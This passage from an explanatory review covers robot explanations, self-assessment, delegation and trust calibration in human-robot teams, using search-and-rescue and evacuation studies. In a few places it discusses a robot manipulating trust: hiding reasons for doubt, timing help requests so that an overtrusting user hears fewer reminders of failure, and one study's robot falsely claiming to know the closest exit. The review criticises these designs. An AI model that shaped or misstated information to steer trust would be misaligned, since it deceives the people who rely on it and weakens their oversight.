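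*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested adapting explanations to the situation. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 46 students and recent graduates led a team with software-controlled robots. The robots sometimes acted on their own, sometimes gave advice and sometimes asked for it. In a pre-study, other participants had ranked types of explanation for each of these situations. The robots alternated between the two highest-ranked types for the situation with half the team leaders, and chose types at random with the other half.

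Team leaders who received the adapted explanations were more satisfied with them (5.87 against 5.07 on a 7-point scale) and reported more trust in the robots (5.32 against 4.84). But they did not save significantly more survivors (36.2 per cent against 34.4), and their situation awareness was not significantly better. They also followed the robots' advice less often, 4.70 times on average against 6.17.

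Trust was higher with the adapted explanations but reliance was lower, so measuring only trust or only reliance could be misleading. The explanations may have helped team leaders to recognise poor advice, or led them to reject good advice. The number of survivors does not clearly show either effect.

The study is also weak evidence for adapting explanations to individuals. Kap had fixed the explanation types for each situation beforehand, so the robots did not learn about the person during the task. In the pre-study, explanations that list the factors behind a decision came first in all three situations. The benefit may have come from using popular types more often. Always using that type might have satisfied people just as well, but the experiment compared adaptation only with random choice.

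A robot could instead adapt to what it can measure reliably, such as how many seconds remain before a turn, whether the medic has acknowledged the last message, and which language and role she chose before the mission. When time is short, it can shorten the message without changing the order of its parts. Kox and colleagues also mention a model that estimates trust and workload in real time, which designers could use to control how much a robot shows. This is riskier because the robot may say too little if it underestimates how much attention the medic has to spare. A robot that used such a model to raise trust could also hide reasons for doubt.

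### When silence is better

The robot should stay silent when it is following the agreed plan and has learned nothing likely to change what its teammate does. When it has something new to report, the designer can weigh the expected benefit of the message against the attention it takes from the teammate's other work. The expected benefit is the chance that the message will change the teammate's decision, multiplied by the average gain from that change.

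Suppose "approaching bridge" has a 1 per cent chance of changing what the medic does, and the change would save 60 seconds. The expected benefit is 0.6 seconds, but the message takes about one second to hear, so the robot should not send it. A message about an unexpected detour might have a 20 per cent chance of changing her decision and save five minutes when it does. Its expected benefit is 60 seconds, so the robot should send it even though the full explanation takes 11 seconds. These figures are invented, and a real team would have to weigh injuries as well as time.

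When and how much the robot should explain depends on what the medic is doing. If she is stopping heavy bleeding, even two seconds of distraction may do more harm than a late arrival. The robot should then wait in a safe place, put the reason on its display, and speak when she has finished. If it cannot wait safely, it should take the action that is easiest to reverse and say only what she needs to know to stay safe.

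Giving an unsupported reason can be worse than giving none, because it may persuade the user to accept a bad decision. If the robot has no recorded reason for a turn, it should announce the turn and add "reason unknown" instead of making up a plausible explanation. It should always report a departure from the plan that affects the user, unless speaking would put someone in more danger than staying silent.

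Long periods of silence also cause problems. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, reports that people make more errors when their workload is very low as well as when it is very high. Constant updates are a poor remedy because people may learn to ignore them. It is better to give the operator a useful task and let her ask the robot for its status when she wants it.

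The team also has to agree on what silence means. If the medic knows that the robot speaks only when the plan changes, she can assume that a quiet robot is still following the plan. But the robot would also be quiet if its speaker broke or it lost its radio link. A small steady light on the robot, or a regular signal to her tablet that triggers a warning if it stops, would let her tell the difference without having to listen to messages.

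## Using explanations to decide who does what

A medic who is told why her robot left the track may still doubt that it should be choosing the route at all. This is a question of delegation, and decisions can pass between her and the robot in either direction. An explanation helps her decide who should choose the route only if it shows how well the robot is likely to do the job, and in what conditions.

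### Three levels of delegation

She can hand over a single action, a set procedure or a goal, and each requires her to know more beforehand.

| What she delegates | Example | What she must know first |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | "Drive to the gate and stop." | Whether the robot can do this now, on this ground |
| A set procedure | "Follow the track, stop at each crossing, report at the gate." | What each step assumes, and what the robot does if the assumption fails |
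| A goal | "Get the blood to the aid post by 14:30." | How the robot weighs time, cargo and safety, what it may not do, and when it will hand a decision back |

When she orders one action at a time, she sees each result before giving the next order, so she usually loses only one action to a misjudgment. But she can do little else in the meantime. A procedure frees her for longer. Because she has chosen the steps, the robot's priorities hardly matter until a step fails. If the procedure ends with "otherwise find another way", she has given the robot a goal, perhaps without noticing.

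Goal-oriented delegation means telling the robot what to achieve and letting it choose how. An order to deliver blood, for example, doesn't specify whether the robot may cross a field in view of the enemy, or shake the blood badly to save two minutes, so the robot's priorities and limits belong in the briefing. The person giving the order can also ask for the plan the robot would follow now, which is a quick way to check whether it has interpreted the goal as intended.

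The robot's level of autonomy can change during a task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, note that the person, the robot or either one may start a change. Too much autonomy can damage the robot or end the mission, and too little wastes a supervisor's time. The medic might let the robot pursue a goal on the open track, then go back to allowing only single actions at a damaged bridge.

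### How a robot estimates its chances

In their 2021 review *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues describe delegation as a cycle. The robot assesses its own proficiency and reports the result. The person interprets the report and reacts, for example by asking a question or clearing an obstacle. The robot then uses that reaction to revise its assessment or its report.

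Self-assessment is the robot's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a given task in given conditions. Norton and colleagues add a time limit and a standard of success to this definition. An estimate of "94 per cent" is of little use to the medic unless she knows the deadline, the weather, and whether blood that arrives warm counts as delivered. They also distinguish a bare estimate from an explanation of its causes, such as "60 per cent, because of smoke". A medic who knows the smoke has just cleared can correct an estimate explained in this way.

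Many robots estimate their chances of success by simulating the task. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) proposes sampling from records of the robot's performance to estimate how likely it is to succeed and where it will most probably fail. The likely point of failure can be more useful than the chance of success, because the team can use it to divide the work. If the robot is most likely to fail at opening a heavy door, a medic can open the door and leave the rest to the robot.

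Conlon and colleagues use a measure called outcome assessment. The robot simulates the task many times and compares each result with the worst one the user would accept. Results count for more the further they lie from that threshold. The software compares the total for results better than the threshold with the total for those worse than it, then converts the comparison into one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

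These labels are not probabilities, because they depend on how early or late the robot is as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose that the blood must arrive within 20 minutes, and that in 100 simulated trips the robot is two minutes early 90 times and 40 minutes late ten times. It succeeds in 90 per cent of trips, but the late ones add up to 400 minutes and the early ones to only 180, so its confidence label would be low. This is sensible if a long delay is much worse than a short one. If the blood spoils at 20 minutes, any delay is equally bad, and the medic needs to know the 90 per cent success rate instead.

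*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out that a robot's confidence is useful only if it reflects how well its models, data and algorithms fit the task.

### When a report improves the choice

An invented example shows how useful a report can be. A robot that fetches equipment from damaged buildings succeeds 98 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in smoke. The air is clear in 80 per cent of tasks. A person with breathing apparatus succeeds 85 per cent of the time in either condition.

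Of 1,000 tasks, 800 have clear air and 200 have smoke. If the team always sends the robot, it succeeds in 784 of the clear tasks and 120 of the smoky ones, or 90.4 per cent overall. That is better than the person's 85 per cent, so a team that knows only the robot's average should always send the robot. If the robot reports whether the air is clear, and the team sends it only on clear tasks, the person succeeds in 170 of the smoky ones and the overall success rate rises to 95.4 per cent.

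| Who does the task | Success |
|---|---|
| Always the person | 85.0% |
| Always the robot | 90.4% |
| The robot in clear air, the person in smoke | 95.4% |
| As above, but the robot mistakes smoke for clear air half the time | 92.9% |
| As the robot reports, but it reports clear air or smoke at random | 87.7% |

An accurate report helps only in the 200 smoky tasks, where it changes who goes. It would add nothing if the team could already see the smoke. It also wouldn't help if the person succeeded only 55 per cent of the time in smoke, because the robot would then be the better choice with or without smoke.

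If the robot mistakes smoke for clear air in half of the smoky tasks, the team sends it into 100 of them and loses 25 successes. When it reports clear air, it succeeds in 844 of 900 tasks, or 93.8 per cent, rather than the 98 per cent it would state. The team should still follow these reports, since 93.8 per cent is more than 85. Following random reports, however, is worse than always sending the robot.

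An explanation helps a team delegate when it is correct and changes the team's choice. Even an explanation that faithfully reports the robot's reasoning can mislead the team if the robot has mistaken smoke for clear air.

A second check can catch some of these errors. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) take a method that predicts whether a robot will succeed and add another that estimates whether the prediction is correct. In the example, catching a smoky task raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, and a false alarm in clear air lowers it by 13. Following the warnings therefore helps the team as long as more than about a third of them are correct.

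### How people respond to a robot's stated confidence

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such reports online with 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid that was mostly dark until the robot explored it. They could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself, or switch between the two at any time. Craters ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants began each task with five bonus points and lost all five for failing, three for giving up, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand.

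Before some tasks, the robot displayed a label showing its confidence in reaching the goal. For some participants, this confidence label came from 100 simulations of the task. For others, the software picked it at random, to imitate a robot that is bad at assessing itself. All participants also did tasks without a confidence label.

Teams failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than without reports. Participants also gave up more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been abandoned missions. Abandoning a mission is a good result if the robot would otherwise be lost, but it still leaves the blood undelivered.

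People did more of the driving themselves when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, as they should have. But they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. The statistical comparison of failures excluded the random reports, so the study doesn't establish how much harm a wrong report does. The smoke example suggests that a wrong report could do more harm than no report.

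Simulation-based reports did not significantly raise participants' trust ratings, whereas good driving raised them a lot. Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was a poor fit, because it asked about performance and participants may not have counted the reports as part of that. The reports could still have helped people judge when to rely on the robot. Participants rated their trust after each group of tasks, so relying on the robot more in easy tasks and less in hard ones could leave the average unchanged. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), another online navigation study, did find higher trust, along with better performance and better-informed choices of autonomy level.

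### Judging what the robot is trying to do

A robot's high chance of success is no reason to delegate to it if it is pursuing something the person does not want. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied this with 400 people online and a simulated drone. The drone first searched for targets at one of two sites, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants could let it choose the site or give up points to steer it themselves. The drones varied in capability and in their willingness to take risks for more targets.

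After five searches whose results they could see, participants decided whether to delegate mapping and firefighting tasks, this time without seeing the outcomes. Half of the 400 participants believed another person was steering the drone. The delegation results come from the other 200, who knew they were working with a robot.

Both judged capability and judged intention influenced whether people delegated. A statistical model that used only their overall trust predicted their choices clearly less well. What mattered about intention was whether it matched their own. The published coefficients imply that, for someone who preferred the safer option, going from complete disagreement to complete agreement that the drone sought risk cut the odds of delegating to about a sixth. For someone who preferred the riskier option, the same change multiplied the odds by about nine. (In the mapping task,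 the choice was between accuracy and coverage instead of risk.)

People also applied the two judgments separately to new tasks. Their view of the drone's capability carried over better to mapping, which needed the same skill in bad weather, and their view of its willingness to take risks carried over better to firefighting. The differences were small, but they support telling the medic, before she delegates a goal, both what the robot can do and what it will give up to do it.

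She may not be able to work this out by watching. The less capable drone succeeded in 66 per cent of its searches in clear weather and in none in rain or thunderstorms. When it was also cautious, it kept to easier sites and succeeded more often. Of the people who worked with the cautious version, 22.5 per cent mistook it for a highly capable and cautious drone, as did 52.5 per cent of those who thought a person was steering it. A drone can succeed through skill or by choosing easy sites, and an explanation such as "chose the site with fewer targets because I cannot search in rain" would show which. Xie and colleagues' drones gave no explanations, so nobody has tested this with their task.

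People who believed they had a human partner reported more trust than those with a robot, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

### Revising the decision

An estimate the robot makes before setting out can soon become wrong, for example if debris falls across its path. Repeating the full simulation every second would take too much computing, so the method Conlon and colleagues published in 2024 repeats it only when something unexpected happens. The robot continually compares its sensor readings with its predictions to measure how surprising each reading is.

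Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance of covering ten metres in the next ten seconds, 30 per cent for nine metres, 8 per cent for eight and 2 per cent for seven. The software adds up the probabilities of all results less likely than the one that occurred. If the robot covers ten metres, the sum is 0.40. If it covers eight, the sum is 0.02. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.05, covering eight metres would trigger a new simulation and a new report. When the software monitors several quantities, such as position in each direction, it uses the lowest sum.

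Conlon and colleagues tested this in simulated and real navigation. Their only evidence that the updates help a supervisor is a small demonstration, so an experiment still needs to test whether the updates improve people's decisions. A robot that finds the ground easier than expected can also ask for more autonomy. The method cannot detect every error. If smoke slows the robot, the change in speed will trigger a new estimate, but the robot will not make one if it misreads smoke as clear air and everything it measures still fits its predictions.

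People have to revise their decisions too, and the best recent evidence on how well they do it comes from outside robotics. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. On some questions, an agent could answer before its human teammates saw its answer, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the match. The study therefore recorded 387 decisions about whether to let a machine act unchecked, which people also have to decide when they send a robot off alone.

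Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, capturing 79 per cent of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they muted at the best moment in only 9 per cent of cases and too late in 73 per cent. When they muted too early, they were early by an average of almost ten questions in a match of 20. These players learned within seconds whether an agent had been right. A medic who gets one result per delivery has far less evidence and will probably be slower to notice that a robot has got worse.

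On other questions, each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then made a final choice. Across 1,440 such decisions, teams passed up a correct AI answer in only 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped, and replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong one in only 1.7 per cent. But when one agent agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct one 64.5 per cent of the time.

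The agents' stated confidence was little help. Teams that relied on it to revise their answer were right 52.3 per cent of the time, partly because agents that stated the same confidence, such as 90 per cent, were not equally likely to be right. A unit with robots from two makers could have the same problem, so it should test both makers' robots on the same tasks before comparing their stated confidence.

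Players were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues in the question. They were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was correct. Gor and colleagues only observed what players did, so they cannot show that the citations caused the better decisions. Still, their finding supports giving teammates explanations they can check, such as "smoke sensor reads high at the east door", rather than a confidence figure alone.

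### When the robot hands a decision to a person

A robot can also decide to leave a choice to a person. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested this with 72 people, who each carried out two simulated firefighting missions on a laptop. A virtual robot searched 14 offices for victims. Whenever it faced a morally sensitive choice, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured person, it either kept the decision or passed it to the participant. The participant could take over a decision the robot had kept or hand back one it had passed on.

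The robot allocated each decision using a moral sensitivity score from 0 to 6. Firefighters from Rotterdam had identified which features of a fire mattered most, and 54 people had then rated different situations. For sending in firefighters to rescue a victim, the score was 6.47, minus 0.05 for every minute before the building might collapse, minus 1.91 if the temperature was below the safety threshold, and minus 0.48 if the victim was close to the source of the fire. People in the same survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a score of about 4.2.

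Each participant worked with two robots. One made decisions that scored up to 3.5 itself, and the other made those that scored up to 5.0. For example, when a building might collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is high and the victim is far from the source, the decision scores 6.47 minus 2, or 4.47. The less autonomous robot would pass this decision to the participant. The more autonomous one would make it, although the average person in the survey would have been uncomfortable with that.

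All participants saw the situation, the options, the score and the allocation. One group received nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature had contributed to the score, and a third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People who saw the consequences overrode the robot significantly more often than either of the other groups, mostly by making decisions themselves. The overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak. With the more autonomous robot, however, the difference grew once a decision's sensitivity score passed 4.1, while the rate at which the other two groups took over changed little with sensitivity. So the extra interventions were mostly in decisions that the survey suggested people should make.

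The type of explanation had no significant effect on people's trust in the robot's competence or morals. As in Conlon and colleagues' first study, people changed their behavior without a detectable change in the trust they reported.

Verhagen and colleagues recommend explaining consequences, which is reasonable for decisions of this kind because the person has to decide what happens to the victim, and a list of contributing features explains only how the robot reached its score. However, the study does not show that explaining consequences leads to better decisions. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the share of victims rescued, which was at least 82 per cent in every mission, and most participants rescued everyone. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand beforehand, whereas a robot at a real fire would have to predict them.

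The level of autonomy had broader effects. Participants trusted the morals of the less autonomous robot more and agreed with it more. They also had more meaningful human control, meaning that people can steer a system's morally important decisions and be fairly held responsible for them. The researchers scored this control by its weakest component, such as how well a participant understood the robot. It averaged 51 per cent with the less autonomous robot and 47 per cent with the other, and the type of explanation did not significantly change it.

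The right to override the robot was a weak safeguard. With the more autonomous robot, participants took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that scored 4.2 or more. Only 53 per cent of participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although the less autonomous one passed 71 per cent of decisions to people and the more autonomous one passed 19 per cent. A robot that keeps sensitive decisions unless somebody objects will keep most of them. Making the robot ask is safer, as in designs for medical triage that pass uncertain cases to a clinician.

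### Timing requests for help

A robot that asks for help too often wastes its human teammate's time, but if it asks too rarely, it fails or leads the teammate to take over. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a robot that decides when to ask by estimating the teammate's trust. In a simulation, a student supervised a mobile robot arm as it picked objects off shelves. The robot could try on its own or ask the student to steer, and the student could interrupt an attempt. The team gained three points if the robot succeeded alone and one if it asked for help, gained none if the student interrupted, and lost four if the robot failed.

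The researchers first used data from 33 students to model how trust changed and how it affected behaviour. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy tasks and 75 per cent of hard ones. In hard tasks, students let it proceed an estimated 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. The robot's best policy in the model was never to ask in easy tasks, and to ask in hard ones unless the probability that trust was high exceeded about 73 per cent.

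The scoring largely explains this threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard task has a three-quarters chance of gaining three points and a one-quarter chance of losing four, so it is worth 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth about 1.18 points when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking is always worth one point. Ignoring any effect of a request on later trust, attempting and asking are worth the same when the chance of high trust is about 73 per cent.

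In a second experiment, 18 other students worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust. With the trust-aware robot, the median score was 84 rather than 69, and trust ratings were also higher. But the robot that ignored trust never asked for help, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from asking at the right time and how much came from asking at all. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help in a hard task can repair low trust. In their model, the estimated chance of this is 13 per cent, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so there may be no effect.

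More seriously, the policy could work against calibrated trust. In hard tasks, the robot's chance of success is 75 per cent whatever the student thinks of it, but the policy makes it ask when she is likely to interrupt and go ahead when she is not. A student who trusts it too much would get fewer requests, and so fewer reminders that it fails a quarter of the time. A robot in a hospital or a field unit should first decide whether to ask, based on its chance of success, the harm a failure would do and the person's chance of doing better. It could then use an estimate of the person's trust to choose its wording. To someone who trusts it too much, the robot might add, "I fail one in four of these."

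The request should also give the reason and the choice, for example "Smoke at the door, 60 per cent chance alone; will you go?"

### Who answers for an accepted decision

If the robot explains its chances, the medic accepts and the task fails, who is responsible depends partly on whether she had good reason to reject the robot's report. Suppose the robot reported clear air and a 98 per cent chance of success, then failed in smoke. If smoke was pouring out of the door in front of her, she had good reason to reject the report. If she was two streets away with a tablet, most of the responsibility lies with the people who built the smoke detector, tested it and approved it for this work.

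The case looks different if the robot correctly reported smoke and a 60 per cent chance, and she sent it anyway. But comparing that with a person's 85 per cent only makes sense if a person was free to go. If she was the only medic and was treating another casualty, whoever planned the mission without a second person shares the responsibility.

Research on meaningful human control supports looking beyond the person who pressed the button. Verhagen and colleagues describe two conditions from this work. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to properly understand what it can do and what effects it may have. An explanation can provide some of that understanding, but it cannot give someone the time to consider a decision, the authority to refuse it, or an alternative.

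Verhagen and colleagues argue that explaining consequences makes people more aware of their responsibility, because they can foresee what may follow. The same explanation could also be used to shift blame. For example, a supplier could point out that the robot had listed the risks and the medic had accepted them, even if she had only four seconds to read the list. In the detour experiment by Kox and colleagues, participants heard a reason but had to follow the robot, so it would make no sense to hold someone in that position responsible for the route.

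Changes in autonomy make responsibility harder to trace. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, in a research agenda for robots that move between levels of autonomy, call responsibility in such cases underexplored. A medic who approves a set procedure has not agreed to the choices the robot makes if it starts pursuing the goal by other means. The robot should ask before it moves to a higher level, and should not treat silence as consent. Its log should record who started the change, what chance of success the robot reported, how long the medic had to answer, and what other options she had. An investigator could then tell whether she made the decision or only failed to stop it.

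## Testing whether trust became more accurate

An explanation that works as intended leads the medic to follow her robot more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. To check this, a tester has to know whether each recommendation was right and whether the medic followed it. Many studies of explanation report neither, and instead ask people how much they trust the robot.

### What a trust rating can show

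Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, asked 15 people to review loan applications with the help of two AI models, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Each person received one of three kinds of explanation, or none. Average trust on a 5-point scale was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with explanations that people could query.

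The study split fifteen people into four groups of about four, which is too few for a firm conclusion. The main problem is that these averages combine trust in the good model with trust in the bad one, and a larger sample would not fix that. Participants were also more accepting of the bad model when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. If that led them to take its bad advice, the explanations caused overtrust. The website logged every decision, but the paper reports only the questionnaire results.

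Trust ratings also only partly predict behaviour. In a 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues with a simulated scouting robot, the correlation between people's ratings of their trust in the robot's ability and how often they followed its advice was 0.43. Trust therefore accounted for about 19 per cent of the variance in following the advice.

Sanneman and Shah recommend using a trust scale together with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people follow the robot. They point to a scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues whose two central questions are whether the user trusts the system's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. Such ratings can help explain why a unit leaves a good robot unused. But, like a rating, a simple count of how often people follow the robot doesn't distinguish between following right recommendations and following wrong ones.

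### Counting right and wrong recommendations separately

In this invented example, a robot recommends one of two options 100 times and is right 80 times. One group of people receives no explanations, a second receives explanation A and a third receives explanation B. The penalty is 10 units for following a wrong recommendation and 1 unit for rejecting a right one. The last two rows of the table show the results for someone who always follows the robot and someone who always chooses the other option.

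| Group | Right ones followed (of 80) | Wrong ones followed (of 20) | Correct decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 12 | 72 | 136 |
| Explanation A | 76 | 18 | 78 | 184 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 6 | 86 | 68 |
| Always follow | 80 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Always reject | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Explanation A does more harm overall than no explanation, even though it scores better on two common measures. People follow the robot 94 times instead of 76, and they make 78 correct decisions instead of 72. But they also follow six more wrong recommendations, which adds 60 units of harm, while accepting more of the right ones prevents only 12. With these counts, A is worse than no explanation whenever following a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

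Explanation B halves the team's losses but hardly changes how often people follow the robot (78 times against 76), so a tester who counted only how often they followed it would probably conclude that the explanation had no effect. A team that rejected every recommendation would lose 80 units, which is more than with B but less than with A or with no explanation, so the robot's advice is worth having only with B.

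Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, expresses this difference as a single number, d′. It equals z(share of right recommendations followed) − z(share of wrong recommendations followed), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 0.59 without explanations, 0.36 with explanation A and 1.81 with explanation B. Explanation A makes people more willing to follow the robot but worse at telling its good advice from its bad, while explanation B makes them much better at telling the two apart.

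### A faulty robot that explained itself

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few robot experiments that recorded trust, reliance and correct decisions together. They recruited 160 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 140. Each person carried out three missions with one of six versions of the robot. Three versions were always right, and the other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Depending on the version, the robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence figure, or with a list of its sensor readings. It generated these explanations from its own planning model. People found out whether the robot was right when they entered the building.

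| With the faulty robot | No explanation | Confidence figure | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except the share of recommendations followed. With the faultless robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. People followed about nine in ten of that robot's recommendations with or without explanations, although it was never wrong.

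The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of how often people followed right and wrong recommendations, which it does not report separately. Let *F* be the share of recommendations that people followed, *C* the share of correct decisions and *e* the share of recommendations that were wrong. The share of all decisions in which someone followed a wrong recommendation is then (*F* + *e* − *C*) / 2. Wang and colleagues give the robot's error rate as 16.7 per cent. If that rate applies to the faulty robot, people followed about 57 per cent of its wrong recommendations without explanations, 28 per cent with confidence figures and 34 per cent with sensor readings. They followed about 78, 96 and 91 per cent of its right recommendations, respectively.

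On this estimate, the explanations worked like B in the invented example. The figures are approximate because a team whose human member died had to search the town again, so the share of errors may have differed between groups.

An evaluator who saw only the trust ratings could reasonably have concluded the opposite and reported severe overtrust. With confidence figures, people rated the faulty robot at 6.15 and the faultless one at 6.18, even though the faulty one was sometimes dangerously wrong. Without explanations, the gap had been about two points.

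Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the explaining robot more because it was more useful. When the faulty camera disagreed with the other sensors, the robot's stated confidence fell, and people could learn to ignore its verdicts when that figure was below a certain level. People may therefore be right to give a high trust rating to a robot that signals which of its decisions are doubtful, but that much trust would be dangerous if the robot stopped sending the signal.

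The ratings of understanding are harder to defend. People who saw only a confidence figure felt that they understood how the robot decided, almost as much as people who saw its sensor readings. But a figure such as 78 per cent doesn't explain how the robot reached its decision, and those people could not have known that the camera was at fault. Wang and colleagues call this concerning and propose a better test, in which participants choose between body armour and a chemical suit. Someone who has worked out that the camera misses gunmen should put on the armour when the microphone picks up hostile talk, even if the robot reports that the building is safe.

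These results come from a setting where learning was easy, because participants found out within moments whether each recommendation had been right. A medic whose robot works out of sight gets such feedback late or not at all. Also, only one participant was an active service member.

### Overtrust in a robot that gives no reasons

People can also overtrust a robot that explains nothing. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a physical robot guide each volunteer to a meeting room. They then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and the robot pointed to a way out. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

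Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* describes how the robot failed in tests with a total of 42 volunteers. With some of them, it went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before reaching the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. A hidden researcher controlled it throughout. In one of the smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

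The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on the robot's side may have persuaded people that it knew the building. The emergency also mattered, as Computerworld (2016) reported that participants in other experiments without one did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. A later paper from the same line of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), describes as still speculative the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and the robot's resemblance to a human.

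The result is limited as evidence about teammates. The volunteers were mostly students who had just met the robot, and they may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. Trained firefighters who knew the building might well have ignored the robot. But the study shows that explanations are not the only cause of overtrust, so testers need a comparison group that receives no explanations. Otherwise, they might blame an explanation for trust that people would have had without it.

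### Reasons as a sign of competence

An explanation can raise trust in two ways. A person may check the robot's reason and find it sound. Or they may infer that the robot is competent because it can give a reason, which raises trust just as much when the robot is wrong.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, studied this in an online simulation with 238 people. A robot led each person to a meeting room, making an unnecessary figure of eight around some office cubicles on the way. When an emergency began, a simulated crowd ran to the left and the robot pointed to the right, while a timer counted down. The robot used one of four ways to invite the person to follow it.

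| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier study) | 12% |
| A bare invitation | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The third message is a placebo, because it has the form of a reason but contains no information relevant to the decision. It doubled the share who followed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the last two messages had a significant effect compared with no message. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one, because the researchers took the no-message group from their earlier study.

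The most effective message was also misleading, because the robot claimed to know the best way when the two exits were equally far away. Almost half the participants followed it against the movement of the crowd, although they had just seen it take a poor route and did not have time to check its claim. Because neither exit was better, the experiment measured how persuasive the messages were and not whether people decided well.

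In a second experiment, Nayyar and colleagues compared the message about the closest exit with a much longer one that described the emergency and how the robot found exits. The longer message did not persuade more people (39 per cent, against 42 per cent for the shorter one), and it added about 7.5 seconds to the time they took to get out.

Only 12 per cent of people followed the silent robot in the simulation, whereas everyone in the main experiment with real smoke did. One likely reason is the crowd in the simulation. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in such simulations often follow the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Another likely reason is that people in the simulation were sitting safely at a computer. A tester who used only one of these settings could have reported severe overtrust or almost no trust, depending on the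 setting.

### Tracing the critics' evidence

The idea that an empty reason can persuade people goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to push in at a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and 94 per cent with a real one. For 20 pages, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 per cent. Nayyar and colleagues predict that placebos will have more influence in a real evacuation, when people are under stress. The photocopier results give some reason to doubt this, because the empty reason worked only for the small favour, and following a robot out of a burning building is a bigger request.

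Afroogh and colleagues argue in their critical review that explanations often fail to make trust more accurate. Three of the experiments they cite are directly relevant to people who work with robots, although none involved a robot. The original papers support narrower conclusions than Afroogh and colleagues draw from them.

The claim that people trust placebo explanations as much as real ones comes from *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband and colleagues, 2019), a laboratory study of a program that recommended food. The study had only 30 participants, split into three groups of about ten, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It shows that placebo explanations may raise trust, but not that they raise it as much as real ones do.

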